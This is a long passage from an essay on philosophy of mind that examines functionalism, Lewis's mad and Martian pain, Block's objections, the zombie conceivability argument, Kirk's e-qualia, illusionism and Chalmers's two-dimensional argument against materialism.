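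In his 1980 essay *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, Lewis tests these views on two imaginary cases. The madman is a human whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach brings it on, and it makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He doesn't want to get rid of it. But he is in the same physical state as other people in pain. The Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects, but his mind works by hydraulics, and when someone pinches him, small cavities in his feet inflate.

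Lewis thinks that both the madman and the Martian could be in pain. *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (Alward 2004) explains that simple functionalism rules out the madman's pain, because his state doesn't fill the causal role of pain. The identity theory rules out the Martian's, because foot-cavity inflation is not C-fibre firing.

Some real patients somewhat resemble the madman. Block notes that people who have had lobotomies often report that their pains feel the same as before but no longer bother them. If not minding a pain changed its role enough to stop it being a pain, these reports would be contradictory, but many people find them intelligible. A functionalist can reply that enough of the role remains, since the patients still notice the pain and report it. A functionalist can't say this about the madman, whose pain plays almost none of the role.

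Lewis's solution is to say that someone is in pain if they are in the state that usually fills the pain role in the appropriate population. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) lists his four criteria for choosing that population. It should perhaps be us, since the concept of pain is ours. It should include the creature, the creature shouldn't be exceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. The criteria can conflict, but on balance they assign the madman to humanity and the Martian to the Martians, so Lewis can say that both are in pain.

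The drawback is that whether a creature is in pain now depends partly on other creatures. Suppose an atom-for-atom copy of Maria belonged to a species in which C-fibre firing usually played the causal role of thirst. On Lewis's theory there would be a case for calling the copy's state thirst, even though it was internally identical to Maria. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* objects to making pain depend on facts outside the sufferer. *Of Mice and Madmen* argues that a further difficulty also comes from using what is statistically normal in a population to settle what an individual feels, but recommends against abandoning analytic functionalism because of it. Lewis's theory is still consistent with physicalism, because a physical duplicate of the whole world would contain the same populations.

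The versions of functionalism therefore have different implications for Maria's duplicates. The table below shows which duplicates each version implies are in pain when they burn their tongues as she does, assuming that physical states fill the roles in Maria. One silicon copy has a chip for every neuron, while the other matches her only in the roles that common sense recognises.

| Version | Silicon copy, chip for neuron | Silicon copy, common-sense roles only | Physical duplicate |
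|---|---|---|---|
| Machine functionalism | Yes, if it has her machine table and is in the same state | Only if the table is coarse enough | Yes |
| Analytic role functionalism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Role psychofunctionalism | Yes, unless the theory requires neurons at the inputs and outputs | No, if it lacks roles that psychology finds essential | Yes |
| Realizer functionalism that equates all pain with the human realizer | No | No | Yes |
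| Lewis's population version | Yes, if silicon copies count as their own population | The same | Yes, in the same surroundings |

Lewis's verdict on a silicon copy is unclear because his criteria were made for species. Someone who counted the copy as an odd member of the human population would have to say that it isn't in pain, because it lacks the state that usually fills the role of pain in humans.

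### How much detail

The two silicon copies show that functionalists can disagree even when they agree about the role and the realizer. They also have to decide how finely to describe the roles. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block argues that no choice is satisfactory. He calls a theory liberal if it attributes minds to things that have none, and chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them.

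A functionalist could make the theory apply to creatures with any kind of body by describing the roles very abstractly and listing inputs and outputs only by number. Block imagines a wealthy sheik who gains control of Bolivia's economy and manipulates it until its financial states are related to one another as his own mental states are. Any economic quantity can count as a state, even the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. On this version of functionalism, the economy would have a mind, which Block considers absurd. More detailed roles raise a similar worry if a large population carries them out, as in his example of the nation of China.

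Requiring particular inputs and outputs, such as light on the eyes and movements of the limbs, would exclude Bolivia, but it would also exclude intelligent creatures we can imagine that are shaped like snakes or that sense and move things with magnetic fields. Block also describes a person so badly burned that they can communicate only by thinking exciting or dull thoughts, which others read as Morse code from the brain's electrical activity. Here part of the brain has become an output device. If brain states can be physically realized in indefinitely many ways, as functionalists insist, then so can outputs, and no physical description will cover them all.

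Making the internal roles more detailed has the same drawback. Block asks us to imagine Martians who publish in our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists on both planets then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. They might store a great deal and compute little, where we do the reverse. A psychofunctionalist whose theory is about human beings has to say that these Martians have no beliefs or pleasures. Too much detail can even imply that two human beings have different mental states. If one person says "damn" on stubbing a toe and another says "darn", then under a theory that includes this difference their pains are different states, and so is every state that interacts with them.

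Some psychofunctionalists accept the exclusions because they think only psychologically similar creatures should count as having the same mental states. Others hope for a universal psychology that covers all creatures with minds, though Block thinks we can't yet know whether one is possible. He presents his argument as shifting the burden of proof, not as a refutation. Its weight depends on how confident we are in our judgments about such unfamiliar cases. Almost nobody thinks an economy could be in pain, but the imagined Martians are a less obvious case.

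Another proposal is that a mental state must have the right purpose as well as the right causes and effects. Evolution may have given brain states the purpose of thinking, which Bolivia's finances lack. But if particles in a swamp happened to form an atom-for-atom copy of Maria, the copy would have no evolutionary history, so its states would have no purposes and, on this proposal, it would have no mind. Block argues that we should reject any theory with this result. He thinks it absurd that your thoughts would have no content if your grandparents turned out to have formed in a swamp.

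The dilemma doesn't apply to the silicon copy with a chip for every neuron, as long as we describe its inputs and outputs without mentioning neurons. The copy matches Maria at any level of detail a psychologist is likely to need, so every role functionalist who describes inputs and outputs this way has to say that it feels what she feels.

### Zombies and souls

A functionalist about experience has to identify a functional role for each kind of experience, including the taste of coffee, usually by starting from similarities between experiences. For example, the experience of a very reddish orange might be the state that certain colour samples produce and that leads people to judge it more like the experience of red than the experience of orange. A full account would describe every colour experience by its similarities to others, and do the same for tastes. A functionalist who thinks experiences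 consist entirely in these roles has to deny that functional duplicates can have different experiences, or that one can have experiences while the other has none.

Lewis accepts this consequence. He ends his essay by insisting that pain is a feeling, so a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of how that state feels. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) adds that it would be "defeat" to admit that possibilities could be alike in every respect materialists and functionalists recognise and still differ.

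Functionalism also implies that zombies are impossible, provided that physical states fill the roles in us. Suppose that to taste bitterness is to have a state that fills a certain role, and that activity in Maria's neurons fills it. Her physical duplicate has the same activity with the same causes and effects. So it has a state that fills the role, and it tastes bitterness. If role functionalists are right about what tasting bitterness is, this holds in every possible world. Realizer functionalists reach the same conclusion more directly, because the duplicate has the state they identify with the taste, though on Lewis's version the duplicate must also have the same surroundings.

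The argument doesn't work for someone who is a functionalist only about beliefs and desires, or who thinks functional organisation produces experience merely as a matter of natural law. Chalmers holds the second view, so he can accept that the silicon copy has experiences and still hold that zombies are metaphysically possible.

The proviso about physical states matters because functionalism doesn't specify what fills the roles. Block remarks that an immaterial soul could operate an automaton if it followed the machine table. If states of a soul filled the roles in Maria, copying all her atoms might not copy those states, and functionalism alone would not guarantee that the duplicate tasted anything. Most functionalists accept the proviso because they think it overwhelmingly likely that whatever causes our movements is physical.

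Functionalism doesn't entail physicalism, because it allows that non-physical states could fill mental roles. Putnam and Fodor took functionalism to show that physicalism is false, whereas Lewis and David Armstrong took it to show that physicalism is true. By "physicalism", Putnam and Fodor meant the claim that each type of mental state is a single type of physical state, which multiple realizability seems to refute. That argument doesn't count against physicalism as a claim about whole worlds, but to derive this claim from functionalism, one has to add that everything that fills a mental role in our world is physical. Lewis could remain a physicalist while allowing that an angel's pain would be non-physical, because he didn't think our world contained any angels.

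## Whether a physical duplicate without experience is conceivable

The zombie argument tries to refute physicalism by reasoning alone. In its simplest form it goes like this:

- Zombies are conceivable.
- Whatever is conceivable is possible.
- So zombies are possible.

If zombies are conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, then zombies are possible and physicalism is false. This reasoning is valid, so physicalists have to reject one of the premises. A priori physicalists deny that zombies are conceivable, while most a posteriori physicalists deny that whatever is conceivable is possible.

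### How strict the standard has to be

Almost anyone can agree that zombies, physical duplicates without experience, are conceivable if the standard is loose enough. In 1997 the physicalist Christopher Hill argued that no substantive a priori ties connect the concept of pain with the concept of C-fibre firing, because a person can master either concept without the other. People talked about pain for thousands of years before anyone had heard of C-fibres. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that by this test it is also conceivable that pi is an exact fraction, which Lambert proved impossible. If the standard is this loose, it is absurd to say that whatever is conceivable is possible. The zombie argument therefore needs a stricter standard, by which zombies are conceivable only if reasoning alone cannot rule them out.

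People can also misdescribe what they are imagining. Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, gives the example of someone who claims to conceive that Fermat's last theorem is false by picturing leading mathematicians announcing a counterexample. The theorem is true, so this person has pictured mathematicians making a mistake. Philosophers who claim to picture a zombie may similarly have pictured something else.

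Chalmers finds it obvious that a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person without experience, is conceivable. He compares it to a mile-high unicycle. In both cases, he argues, the description seems coherent, though nobody can prove that it contains no hidden contradiction, and anyone who disagrees should say roughly where the contradiction lies. The comparison is not quite fair, because we understand unicycles far better than consciousness. Chalmers accepts that intuitions about such cases are hard to judge, and he offers five arguments to support his intuition about zombies.

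### Chalmers's case for conceivability

Suppose that tiny people disable Maria's brain and take over its work. Each of them uses a phone to receive and send the signals that one neuron would have handled. Maria's body goes on drinking coffee and complaining that it is bitter. Functionalists will say that the whole system tastes the coffee, but many other people find this hard to believe. Chalmers suspects that the system would be conscious, but his argument requires only that people can deny this without contradicting themselves. If a description of the tiny people doesn't guarantee any experience, he sees no reason why a description of neurons organised in the same way should, since the concept of a neuron has no more to do with experience than the concept of a small person with a phone. If he is right, it is also conceivable that a creature could have Maria's neurons and no experience,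 which would make it a zombie.

This step is hard to resist once we accept the starting point. It also removes a source of confusion, since we are so used to finding brains and experience together that we may mistake a regular connection for a logical one. The starting point, that the head full of people could conceivably lack consciousness, is more doubtful. The physicalist Brian Loar questioned it, and analytic functionalists have to deny it. The argument therefore works best against physicalists who have already given up defining experience by its role.

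Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a zombie without imagining its billions of neurons, in reply to the objection that nobody can imagine so many. If the details of the neurons matter to experience, this is presumably because they allow the creature to perceive, categorise and report things, and we can suppose, without picturing each neuron, that a zombie does all this.

His argument from swapped colours has a more modest conclusion. If we can coherently describe a physical duplicate who sees blue where Maria sees red, then we cannot work out a priori from the physical facts what her experiences are like. But we might still be able to work out that she has some experience, so someone could accept that swapped colours are conceivable and deny that zombies are.

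Chalmers also argues from how we know about experience. In his view, someone who knew every physical fact about the universe but had never had an experience would have no reason to think that experiences existed. They would notice that certain organisms claimed to have mysterious inner feelings, and might reasonably conclude that those organisms had no such feelings. We know that experiences exist only because each of us has them. Philosophers have long worried about how we know that other people have minds, but not about how we know that other countries have economies, because anyone with enough physical information could work that out.

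Frank Jackson (1982) makes a related point with the story of Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If this is a new fact, the physical facts do not entail it a priori, because otherwise she could have worked it out in her room. Lewis and Laurence Nemirow reply that she gains only abilities, such as recognising and imagining red. Jackson later gave up the argument and became a physicalist. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, draws a more cautious conclusion from similar intuitions. He compares the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres with the claim that heat is the motion of molecules. Once we know how moving molecules do everything that heat does, nothing about heat is left to explain, but when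 we know everything C-fibres do, we can still ask why their firing hurts. Levine calls this the explanatory gap. It is a gap in our understanding, and as Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap* stresses, it does not by itself show that the pain and the firing are two different things.

Chalmers's remaining argument is that nobody has defined experience in a way that would let a physical description entail it. The only serious candidates are functional, such as defining a conscious state as one that its owner can report. Chalmers thinks this changes the subject, making the problem easier without solving it. He adds that functional concepts have vague boundaries. Whether a computer virus is alive depends partly on how we choose to use the word "alive", but whether there is anything it is like to be a mouse doesn't seem to depend on our choice of words.

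Chalmers admits that these five arguments overlap, and that most of them follow from the same intuition, that our own experience gives us something to explain besides what brains do. The arguments will probably convince anyone who has this intuition, but a reader without it can resist all five.

### Whether anyone has really imagined a zombie

In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Daniel Dennett (1995) argues that people who claim to conceive of zombies haven't tried hard enough. He thinks they set out to imagine a creature that behaves exactly as we do and then forget part of the definition. Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger, for instance, thought it highly unlikely that zombies would ever develop words for mental states. But if conscious people were likely to develop such words, creatures that behave exactly like them were just as likely to. Dennett's students tended to make another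 mistake, supposing that a zombie would pull its hand off a hot stove but wouldn't dread being burned again.

To prevent such mistakes, Dennett introduces the "zimbo", a zombie that can form beliefs about its own internal states. Any zombie that behaved just like Maria would have to be a zimbo, because we can ask Maria what the coffee was like, and then what it was like to think about that question. Her zimbo would dwell on the bitterness, wonder why it was so unpleasant and believe itself to be conscious. Dennett thinks that once we have included all this, we have described a conscious being. He compares removing its consciousness to removing someone's health while leaving every part of their body working perfectly. Anyone who thinks they can imagine that must be picturing health as a separate part.

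Chalmers avoids the mistakes Dennett describes. The zombie twin he imagines writes at length about the mystery of consciousness and argues with zombie materialists. Chalmers has included everything Dennett asks for, and he still finds no contradiction. Dennett's comparison with health remains, but it works only if consciousness, like health, is just a matter of things functioning as they should, which Chalmers disputes.

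In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers gives a similar answer to other comparisons of this kind. Dennett had suggested that people who see a special problem about consciousness are like the vitalists, who thought that living things needed more than physical mechanisms. On Chalmers's account, the vitalists doubted whether mere matter could grow, adapt and reproduce. Once biologists had explained how it could, no further question remained about why growth and reproduction should be accompanied by life. Paul Churchland proposed a parallel with light, in which someone claims to conceive of a universe physically like ours where everything is dark. Chalmers replies that we can make sense of this only by imagining that light waves travel as usual but nobody has the experience of seeing, so the parallel relies on the same intuition about experience that it was meant to discredit.

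If, as Dennett argues, people often imagine a cruder creature than they intended, then the ease with which they seem to imagine zombies is poor evidence that zombies are conceivable. But a contradiction in the idea of a zombie would be much better evidence that zombies are inconceivable, and Dennett does not derive one without assuming that consciousness consists of the capacities he lists.

### Experiences that do nothing

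Kirk believes he has found a contradiction. He argues that a zombie already has all our physical parts, so anything added to make it conscious would have to be non-physical. Every physical effect in the zombie's world also already has a physical cause, so the addition could have no physical effects. Kirk calls such additions "e-qualia", short for epiphenomenal qualia. He concludes that anyone who finds zombies conceivable must also find it conceivable that there are people who consist only of a working body and the e-qualia it produces, which have no effects on anything, including one another.

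Such people are supposed to have experiences like ours, which we can attend to, compare and remember. Maria may notice that today's coffee is more bitter than yesterday's. To do so she has to store and retrieve information, and these are causal processes. E-qualia are inert, so her body alone must carry out these processes. Kirk then asks what could make any of these bodily processes concern her e-qualia.

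Kirk answers with a story about his zombie twin, Zob. An odd change in the laws of nature makes the visual processes in Zob's brain cause moving pictures on the soles of his feet that correspond exactly to those processes. Zob never looks at his feet, and clearly none of his thoughts are about the pictures. If we gave him e-qualia instead, they would stand in the same relation to his thoughts, since his brain would cause them, they would correspond to its processes, and they would have no effect on it. It would make no difference that e-qualia are non-physical and invisible. People with e-qualia would therefore have no "epistemic contact" with their own experiences, and so could not notice or think about them. Kirk concludes that the story of e-qualia contradicts itself, and that the idea of a zombie, which led to it, must do so too.

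Chalmers denies that we need a causal connection to know our own experiences. He thinks that having an experience already means standing in a close relation to it, which he calls acquaintance. Unlike Zob's pictures, which are not part of his point of view, the bitterness of Maria's coffee is part of hers, so it doesn't have to send her a signal. Memory is harder to explain this way, since yesterday's bitterness is over. Chalmers suggests that yesterday's experience justified a belief that Maria had at the time, and that this belief, not the bitterness, causes the one she has now. Kirk can object that "acquaintance" only names the contact he says is impossible, and that Chalmers hasn't explained how anything inert could provide it.

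Howard Robinson proposes that a thought could be about an experience because both have a common cause in the brain. Sepetyi (2021), in *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide*, thinks dualists could give this reply to Kirk but prefers a different one. Kirk assumes that noticing and comparing are physical processes. A dualist can say instead that conscious thought is also non-physical, and that experiences affect thoughts even if neither affects the body.

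Sepetyi also questions the move from zombies to e-qualia. If we add inert experiences to a zombie world, and Kirk is right that nobody there could think about them, then we have described people who cannot notice their own experiences. This is peculiar but not contradictory. Their brains may contain states exactly like our thoughts about experience, but those states would not be about anything, just as someone who hallucinates a table isn't seeing the real table that happens to stand in the same place. Kirk gets a contradiction only by insisting that these people can notice their experiences, which believers in zombies don't have to accept.

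I think this is the best reply to Kirk. His argument is a serious problem for epiphenomenalists, who often discuss experiences that they think cause nothing. It is less of a problem for someone who claims only that a physical description leaves open whether there is any experience.

### What we may not know about matter

Stoljar has a different reason for doubting that anyone has conceived of a zombie. A zombie must match Maria in every physical respect, and we probably don't know all the physical facts relevant to experience. Chalmers defines his zombie twin by the properties a completed physics would describe, but no one has a completed physics.

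Suppose an envelope contains the number 91. Someone who hasn't opened it may see no contradiction in supposing that the number is prime. But 91 is 7 times 13, so anyone who knew which number it was could rule this out by reasoning alone. If Stoljar is right, we are in the position of someone who hasn't opened the envelope when we suppose that a creature has all of Maria's physical properties, whatever they may be, but no experience.

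Chalmers would reply that we know enough about the physical facts we're missing to see that they won't rule out zombies. He holds that physical explanations tell us about structure and function, so future physics will give us more of both, and we can suppose that a zombie has these too. Stoljar can answer that physical facts need not all be about structure and function, since matter may also have the hidden nature that Russellian monists believe in.

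On Stoljar's view, a physicalist can explain why zombies seem conceivable and still hope for a physical explanation of consciousness. But the view gives no idea what the missing facts might be like, so it supports suspending judgment more than it supports concluding that zombies are inconceivable.

Alexander Carruth argued in 2016 that a general theory of properties may rule zombies out, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. We usually distinguish what a thing is disposed to do from the qualities it has. The theory of "powerful qualities" holds that every property is both a disposition and a quality, and that the two are identical. Carruth thinks the zombie argument treats physical properties as dispositions and experiential ones as qualities. A zombie has all of Maria's dispositions, so if dispositions are identical with qualities, it must also have the corresponding qualities,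 including the bitterness of the coffee.

Henry Taylor replied in 2017 that this relies on an implausible way of distinguishing the physical from the experiential, because physical properties are not only dispositions. To show that zombies are inconceivable, Carruth also needs it to be knowable a priori, by reasoning alone, that Maria's dispositions are identical with her qualities. If the theory is true but we cannot know it that way, zombies are impossible but still conceivable.

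### The zombie that claims to be conscious

Maria sips her coffee and says, "I am conscious, and this tastes bitter." Her zombie twin says the same. We can explain the twin's words entirely in physical terms, from the coffee on its tongue through the activity in its brain to the movements of its mouth. The same processes occur in Maria. If they fully explain the twin's words, they fully explain hers too, and her experience plays no part in the explanation. This is odd, because she is talking about her experience.

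Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment, and thinks it is the greatest difficulty for views like his. He uses "judgment" for a functional state, one that disposes a creature to say certain things and draw certain conclusions, so that we can speak of a zombie's judgments without deciding whether it has thoughts in a fuller sense. The paradox arises from four claims, all of which he accepts:

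- Every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause.
- The physical facts entail a priori what people judge.
- The physical facts do not entail a priori that anyone has experience.
- We know that we have experience.

Together, the claims about physical causes and judgments imply that Maria's judgments about her experience all have physical explanations. If the physical facts don't entail experience, these explanations would be equally good even if she had no experience. It is then hard to see how her judgments can amount to knowledge. By contrast, when she judges that there is coffee in her cup, the coffee is part of why she thinks so.

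Chalmers thinks physical systems of the right design would naturally talk this way. He imagines a machine that perceives its surroundings and can reflect on what it perceives. Its designers would have no reason to give it access to its lowest-level workings. If we asked how it knew that a tricycle was red, it would say that the tricycle just looked red, not that sensors 78 to 84 were active in a certain pattern. It might then wonder why red looked that way rather than some other way. We could explain all these remarks by the machine's design without settling whether it had any experience.

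Another question is what a zombie's words mean. When it smells roasting coffee and says "I love that smell", it can hardly be lying, since it has no idea that anything is missing. Nigel Thomas argued in 1996 that believers in zombies face problems whether they call such remarks true, false or meaningless. Chalmers thinks that an everyday remark like "I have regained consciousness" could count as true, because the zombie has woken up, but that its philosophical claims about consciousness are false. He suggests that the experience of red may help give us our concept of that experience, in which case the zombie's concept has less content than ours. The zombie would still say the same things we do, and our own speech would still have a physical explanation.

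### Whether experience is an illusion

If we can explain why people say and believe that they have experience without assuming that they do, we may not need to assume it at all. Illusionists accept this conclusion. Keith Frankish, who helped to establish the name "illusionism" in 2016, holds that when we reflect on our own minds, our experiences seem to have private qualities that no physical description could capture, but that nothing has such qualities. He thinks researchers should try to explain why we are so convinced that we have them. Dennett made a similar claim in 1979, when he wrote that introspection revealed only judgments in his stream of consciousness.

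If illusionists are right, Maria has nothing that her twin lacks. Neither has the special qualities, and both have all the capacities that Dennett includes in consciousness. Dennett therefore says that we are zimboes, and that the supposed contrast between zombies and conscious beings is an illusion. An illusionist may agree that we can conceive of creatures without the special qualities, since on this view we are such creatures. This does not threaten physicalism.

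We reason in a similar way about other beliefs. If fear and the need for comfort explain why people in so many cultures believe in gods, the popularity of the belief is not much evidence that gods exist. Chalmers considers this kind of argument the most powerful one for a reductive view of consciousness, and says that if he were a reductionist, he would be one of this sort.

He rejects it because he thinks experience is different from gods and UFOs. People believe in UFOs partly to explain strange lights in the sky, so a better explanation of the lights gives them less reason to believe in UFOs. But the taste of coffee is itself one of the things we want to explain, and nobody believes in it to explain something else. An account of why Maria talks about the taste leaves the taste unexplained.

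An illusionist can reply that it merely seems to Maria that there is such a taste. Chalmers answers that "seems" has two meanings. It may mean that Maria is disposed to judge that there is a taste, in which case explaining her judgments is enough. Or it may mean that she has a certain kind of experience, in which case the supposed illusion is itself one of the things Chalmers wants to explain. Frankish uses the word only in the first sense, and he can say that Chalmers is assuming the second.

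Maria's twin insists just as firmly that its coffee has a taste. Chalmers doesn't see this as a problem. In his view, the experience itself justifies Maria's belief that she has it, so she has evidence the twin lacks, even though the same brain processes produced both beliefs. He also points out that ordinary sceptical arguments don't cast doubt on experience. Maria can doubt that the cup is real because she might have had the same experience while dreaming, but this gives her no reason to doubt that she is having an experience, since she would be having one in the dream too.

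This position is consistent, but it will convince only those who already believe that there is more to tasting coffee than making judgments about it. In *Inconceivable Minds*, Ross (2013) turns the paradox against the zombie argument, arguing that the argument is untenable if experience is irrelevant to explaining our judgments. One possible reason is that Chalmers's zombie twin also says that zombies are obviously conceivable, and its reasons for saying so have nothing to do with experience. Someone who thinks zombies are conceivable can reply that Chalmers is justified by something the twin lacks, but this makes it hard to treat his sense of obviousness as evidence that should persuade anyone else.

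Identity theorists avoid part of the problem without denying that experience is real. If the taste of coffee is the brain activity that makes Maria speak, then the taste causes her to say that she is conscious. But most of them agree that zombies are conceivable, and Chalmers argues that identity theorists therefore face the paradox too. Even if the identity holds, someone could follow the whole physical explanation of Maria's words without finding out that the coffee tasted of anything.

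## Whether what is conceivable is possible

Most a posteriori physicalists accept that nobody could rule out zombies by reasoning alone, but still think that zombies are impossible. On their view, Maria's brain activity necessarily brings the taste of her coffee with it, just as water is necessarily H2O, even though nobody could establish either by reasoning alone.

### Why Kripke thought pain was different

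Kripke argued for such necessities, but he didn't think they helped the physicalist. His argument starts from heat, which scientists have identified with the motion of molecules. If the identity is true, heat could not have been anything else. Yet it seems easy to imagine heat without moving molecules, which Kripke had to explain. He suggested that we are imagining something other than heat that gives people the sensation heat gives us. Such a thing is possible, but we mistakenly call it heat.

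Kripke argued that this explanation doesn't work for pain. If we seem to imagine pain without C-fibre firing, we can't be imagining something that merely feels like pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. And if we seem to imagine the firing without pain, we can't be imagining pain that nobody feels, as we might imagine heat that nobody feels. We can explain our mistake about heat by saying that we confused heat with the feeling of heat, but pain is itself a feeling. Kripke concluded that physicalists needed some other explanation of why pain and the firing seem separable, and he doubted that they had one.

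Even if nothing could feel like pain without being pain, the argument leaves open that something might resemble C-fibre firing without being C-fibre firing. People who think they are imagining C-fibre firing without pain may be imagining something that only resembles C-fibre firing. To see whether this helps, we need a more exact account of what happens when we conceive of something impossible.

### Evaluating one sentence in two ways

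In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, published in full in 2010, Chalmers uses two-dimensional semantics, a theory of meaning that evaluates a sentence at a possible world in two ways. We can take the world as actual, where we suppose that our surroundings are like that and ask whether we should then accept the sentence. Or we can take it as counterfactual, where we keep our surroundings as they are and ask whether the sentence would have been true if the other world had existed instead.

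The usual example is Twin Earth, an imaginary world where the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes and oceans is XYZ, a compound other than H2O. The table shows whether "water is H2O" is true at each world.

| | Taken as actual | Taken as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Our world, with H2O in the lakes | True | True |
| Twin Earth, with XYZ in the lakes | False | True |

If chemists told us that our lakes had always contained XYZ, we would conclude that water was XYZ, so the sentence "Water is H2O" is false at Twin Earth taken as actual. But our lakes do contain H2O, so our word "water" refers to H2O. If we take Twin Earth as counterfactual, its lakes contain something other than water, and the sentence is true there because water is still H2O.

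Chalmers calls a sentence primarily possible if it is true at some world taken as actual, and secondarily possible if it is true at some world taken as counterfactual. Secondary possibility is the ordinary metaphysical kind. "Water is not H2O" is primarily but not secondarily possible, so someone who conceives that water is not H2O has thought of a possible world but misdescribed it. Chalmers argues that all of Kripke's examples work this way. They show that conceivability does not guarantee secondary possibility, but they are consistent with the principle that everything conceivable is primarily possible.

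### The argument in five steps

Let P be the conjunction of all the microphysical truths about our world, and let Q be a truth about experience, such as that Maria's coffee tastes bitter to her. Chalmers, who calls physicalism "materialism", argues as follows.

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If it is primarily possible, then either it is secondarily possible or Russellian monism is true.
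4. If it is secondarily possible, materialism is false.
5. So either materialism is false or Russellian monism is true.

The argument doesn't depend on zombies, because its first premise requires only that we can conceive of a physical duplicate of Maria who, for a moment, sees a slightly different shade than Maria does at the edge of her visual field. Physicalists who find zombies peculiarly suspect still have to respond to this case.

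Premise 4 follows from what most physicalists mean by physicalism, as long as P includes the statement that our world contains nothing beyond what the physical truths require. Without that statement, a world with extra ectoplasm could be a counterexample to the premise.

Premise 3 concerns a world where P is true and Q is false if we take that world as actual. Such a world threatens physicalism only if P is also true and Q also false there when we take it as counterfactual. Chalmers, following Kripke, thinks Q has the same truth value either way, because any experience that feels like a bitter taste is one.

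P may be different, because we pick out mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration. In some other world a different property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", might do all of this. If we took that world as actual, we would say that things there had mass, just as we would say that XYZ was water. If we took it as counterfactual, we would say that they had only schmass. The zombies we conceive of might be made of things with schmass, and we could then conclude nothing from their lack of experience about duplicates made of things with mass. But this saves physicalism only if experience depends on which property does what mass does, as Russellian monists think it does.

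### Necessities with no matching world

A physicalist who accepts that zombies are conceivable, and who isn't a Russellian monist, has to reject premise 2. When we conceive that water is not H2O, a possible world, Twin Earth, matches what we have in mind. But this physicalist has to say that no possible world matches what we have in mind when we conceive of a zombie, even under another description. Chalmers calls the resulting truth, "if P then Q", a "strong necessity", meaning that it is true at every possible world, including when we take that world as actual, but cannot be established by reasoning alone.

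Philosophers have proposed other strong necessities, which would make this one less unusual. Some theists think that an all-knowing being exists in every possible world, but that nobody could prove this by reasoning alone. If they are right, a world without God is conceivable but impossible. Sydney Shoemaker held that the laws of nature are metaphysically necessary, because a property wouldn't be mass, for example, unless it obeyed certain laws. Brian Garrett used a similar view against the zombie argument in 2009. He argued that if some physical properties essentially have the power to produce consciousness, zombies are impossible even if we can conceive of them.

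Chalmers rejects the theist's view. He argues that Shoemaker's view, even if true, doesn't imply a strong necessity, because there could still be worlds in which schmass obeys different laws. Only a more extreme view, on which no possible world contains any basic properties or laws but ours, would imply one. He adds that neither example would help physicalists much. If God had to exist in every world, that wouldn't make God physical. Similarly, if a strong necessity tied Maria's experience to her brain, the two might still be distinct, as necessitation dualists believe.

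The Continuum Hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute, is a harder case. If it is true but even an ideal reasoner could not discover this, then its falsehood is conceivable but impossible. Chalmers replies that it may be neither true nor false, and that an ideal reasoner might be able to settle it. He also distinguishes failing to rule something out from coherently imagining a situation in which it is true. Nobody can coherently imagine a situation in which a true claim of set theory is false, but he thinks we can coherently imagine a zombie. His argument would therefore survive even if he restricted his principle to what we can coherently imagine.

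Chalmers also has a positive reason for premise 2. We use possible worlds to make sense of what people suppose, infer and mean. A scientist comparing rival theories of gravity reasons about how things would be under each, including the false ones. For this purpose we need a world for every coherent supposition. Chalmers sees no use for a second, narrower set of worlds that are "really" possible. He asks why conceiving of something should be any guide to whether it belonged to such a set. For all we could tell, the set might contain just one world, or some arbitrary number such as 37.

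Physicalists can reply that they have a use for the narrower set of possibilities, because the causal argument gives them independent grounds for identifying experiences with brain states. Chalmers grants that such grounds have some force, but he wants an account of this kind of possibility that does not depend on them. The lack of any clear example outside the mind counts against the physicalist, but how much depends on whether something special about experience would lead us to expect an exception.

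### Two concepts of one property

Many physicalists think that how we think about experience is special, rather than experience itself. Stoljar named this reply the phenomenal concept strategy. Phenomenal concepts are those we use to think about what our experiences are like, as when Maria thinks "this taste". On this view, she can think about a single property as a taste or as a type of brain activity, but the two concepts are so different that she can't get from one to the other by reasoning alone.

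Loar, whose 1990 paper started the discussion, compares phenomenal concepts to the concept a walker might form of an unfamiliar desert plant. The walker learns to recognise others of the same kind without knowing anything about them. A botanist may have a theoretical concept of the same plant, and neither could work out by reasoning alone that they were thinking of the same thing. Loar thinks the concept of a bitter taste is recognitional in this way. He asks why two concepts should have to express two properties, given that properties belong to the world and not to our ways of thinking about it.

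Hill and Brian McLaughlin emphasise that we use different mental faculties to think about experiences and about physical processes. We would expect ideas from separate faculties to seem separable even if they were ideas of the same thing. Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. A sentence that quotes a word contains the word, and he thinks Maria's concept of an experience similarly contains the experience or a faint copy of it. She feels something a little like pain when she thinks of pain, but not when she thinks of neurons, so she is tempted to conclude that neurons leave out the pain. This is a poor reason, because thinking about a thing does not usually involve having it.

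*In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) defends a view close to Papineau's. On Balog's account, when Maria attends to the bitterness she is tasting, the experience itself is part of her concept, and this is why the concept refers to bitterness. It doesn't refer through a description, such as "the state that coffee causes", which Maria could compare with a description of her brain. So Maria can suppose that any physical description is true and still think, without contradiction, that the taste is missing. Balog points out that this would be so even if everything were physical.

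John Perry and others propose that phenomenal concepts resemble "now". Someone could know every physical fact about the universe without knowing that it is now eight o'clock, yet nobody concludes that its being eight o'clock is a non-physical fact. Chalmers replies that this sort of ignorance disappears when we look at the situation from outside. A later historian with all the physical facts would know what time it was, whereas someone with all the physical facts about Maria could still wonder how the coffee tasted to her.

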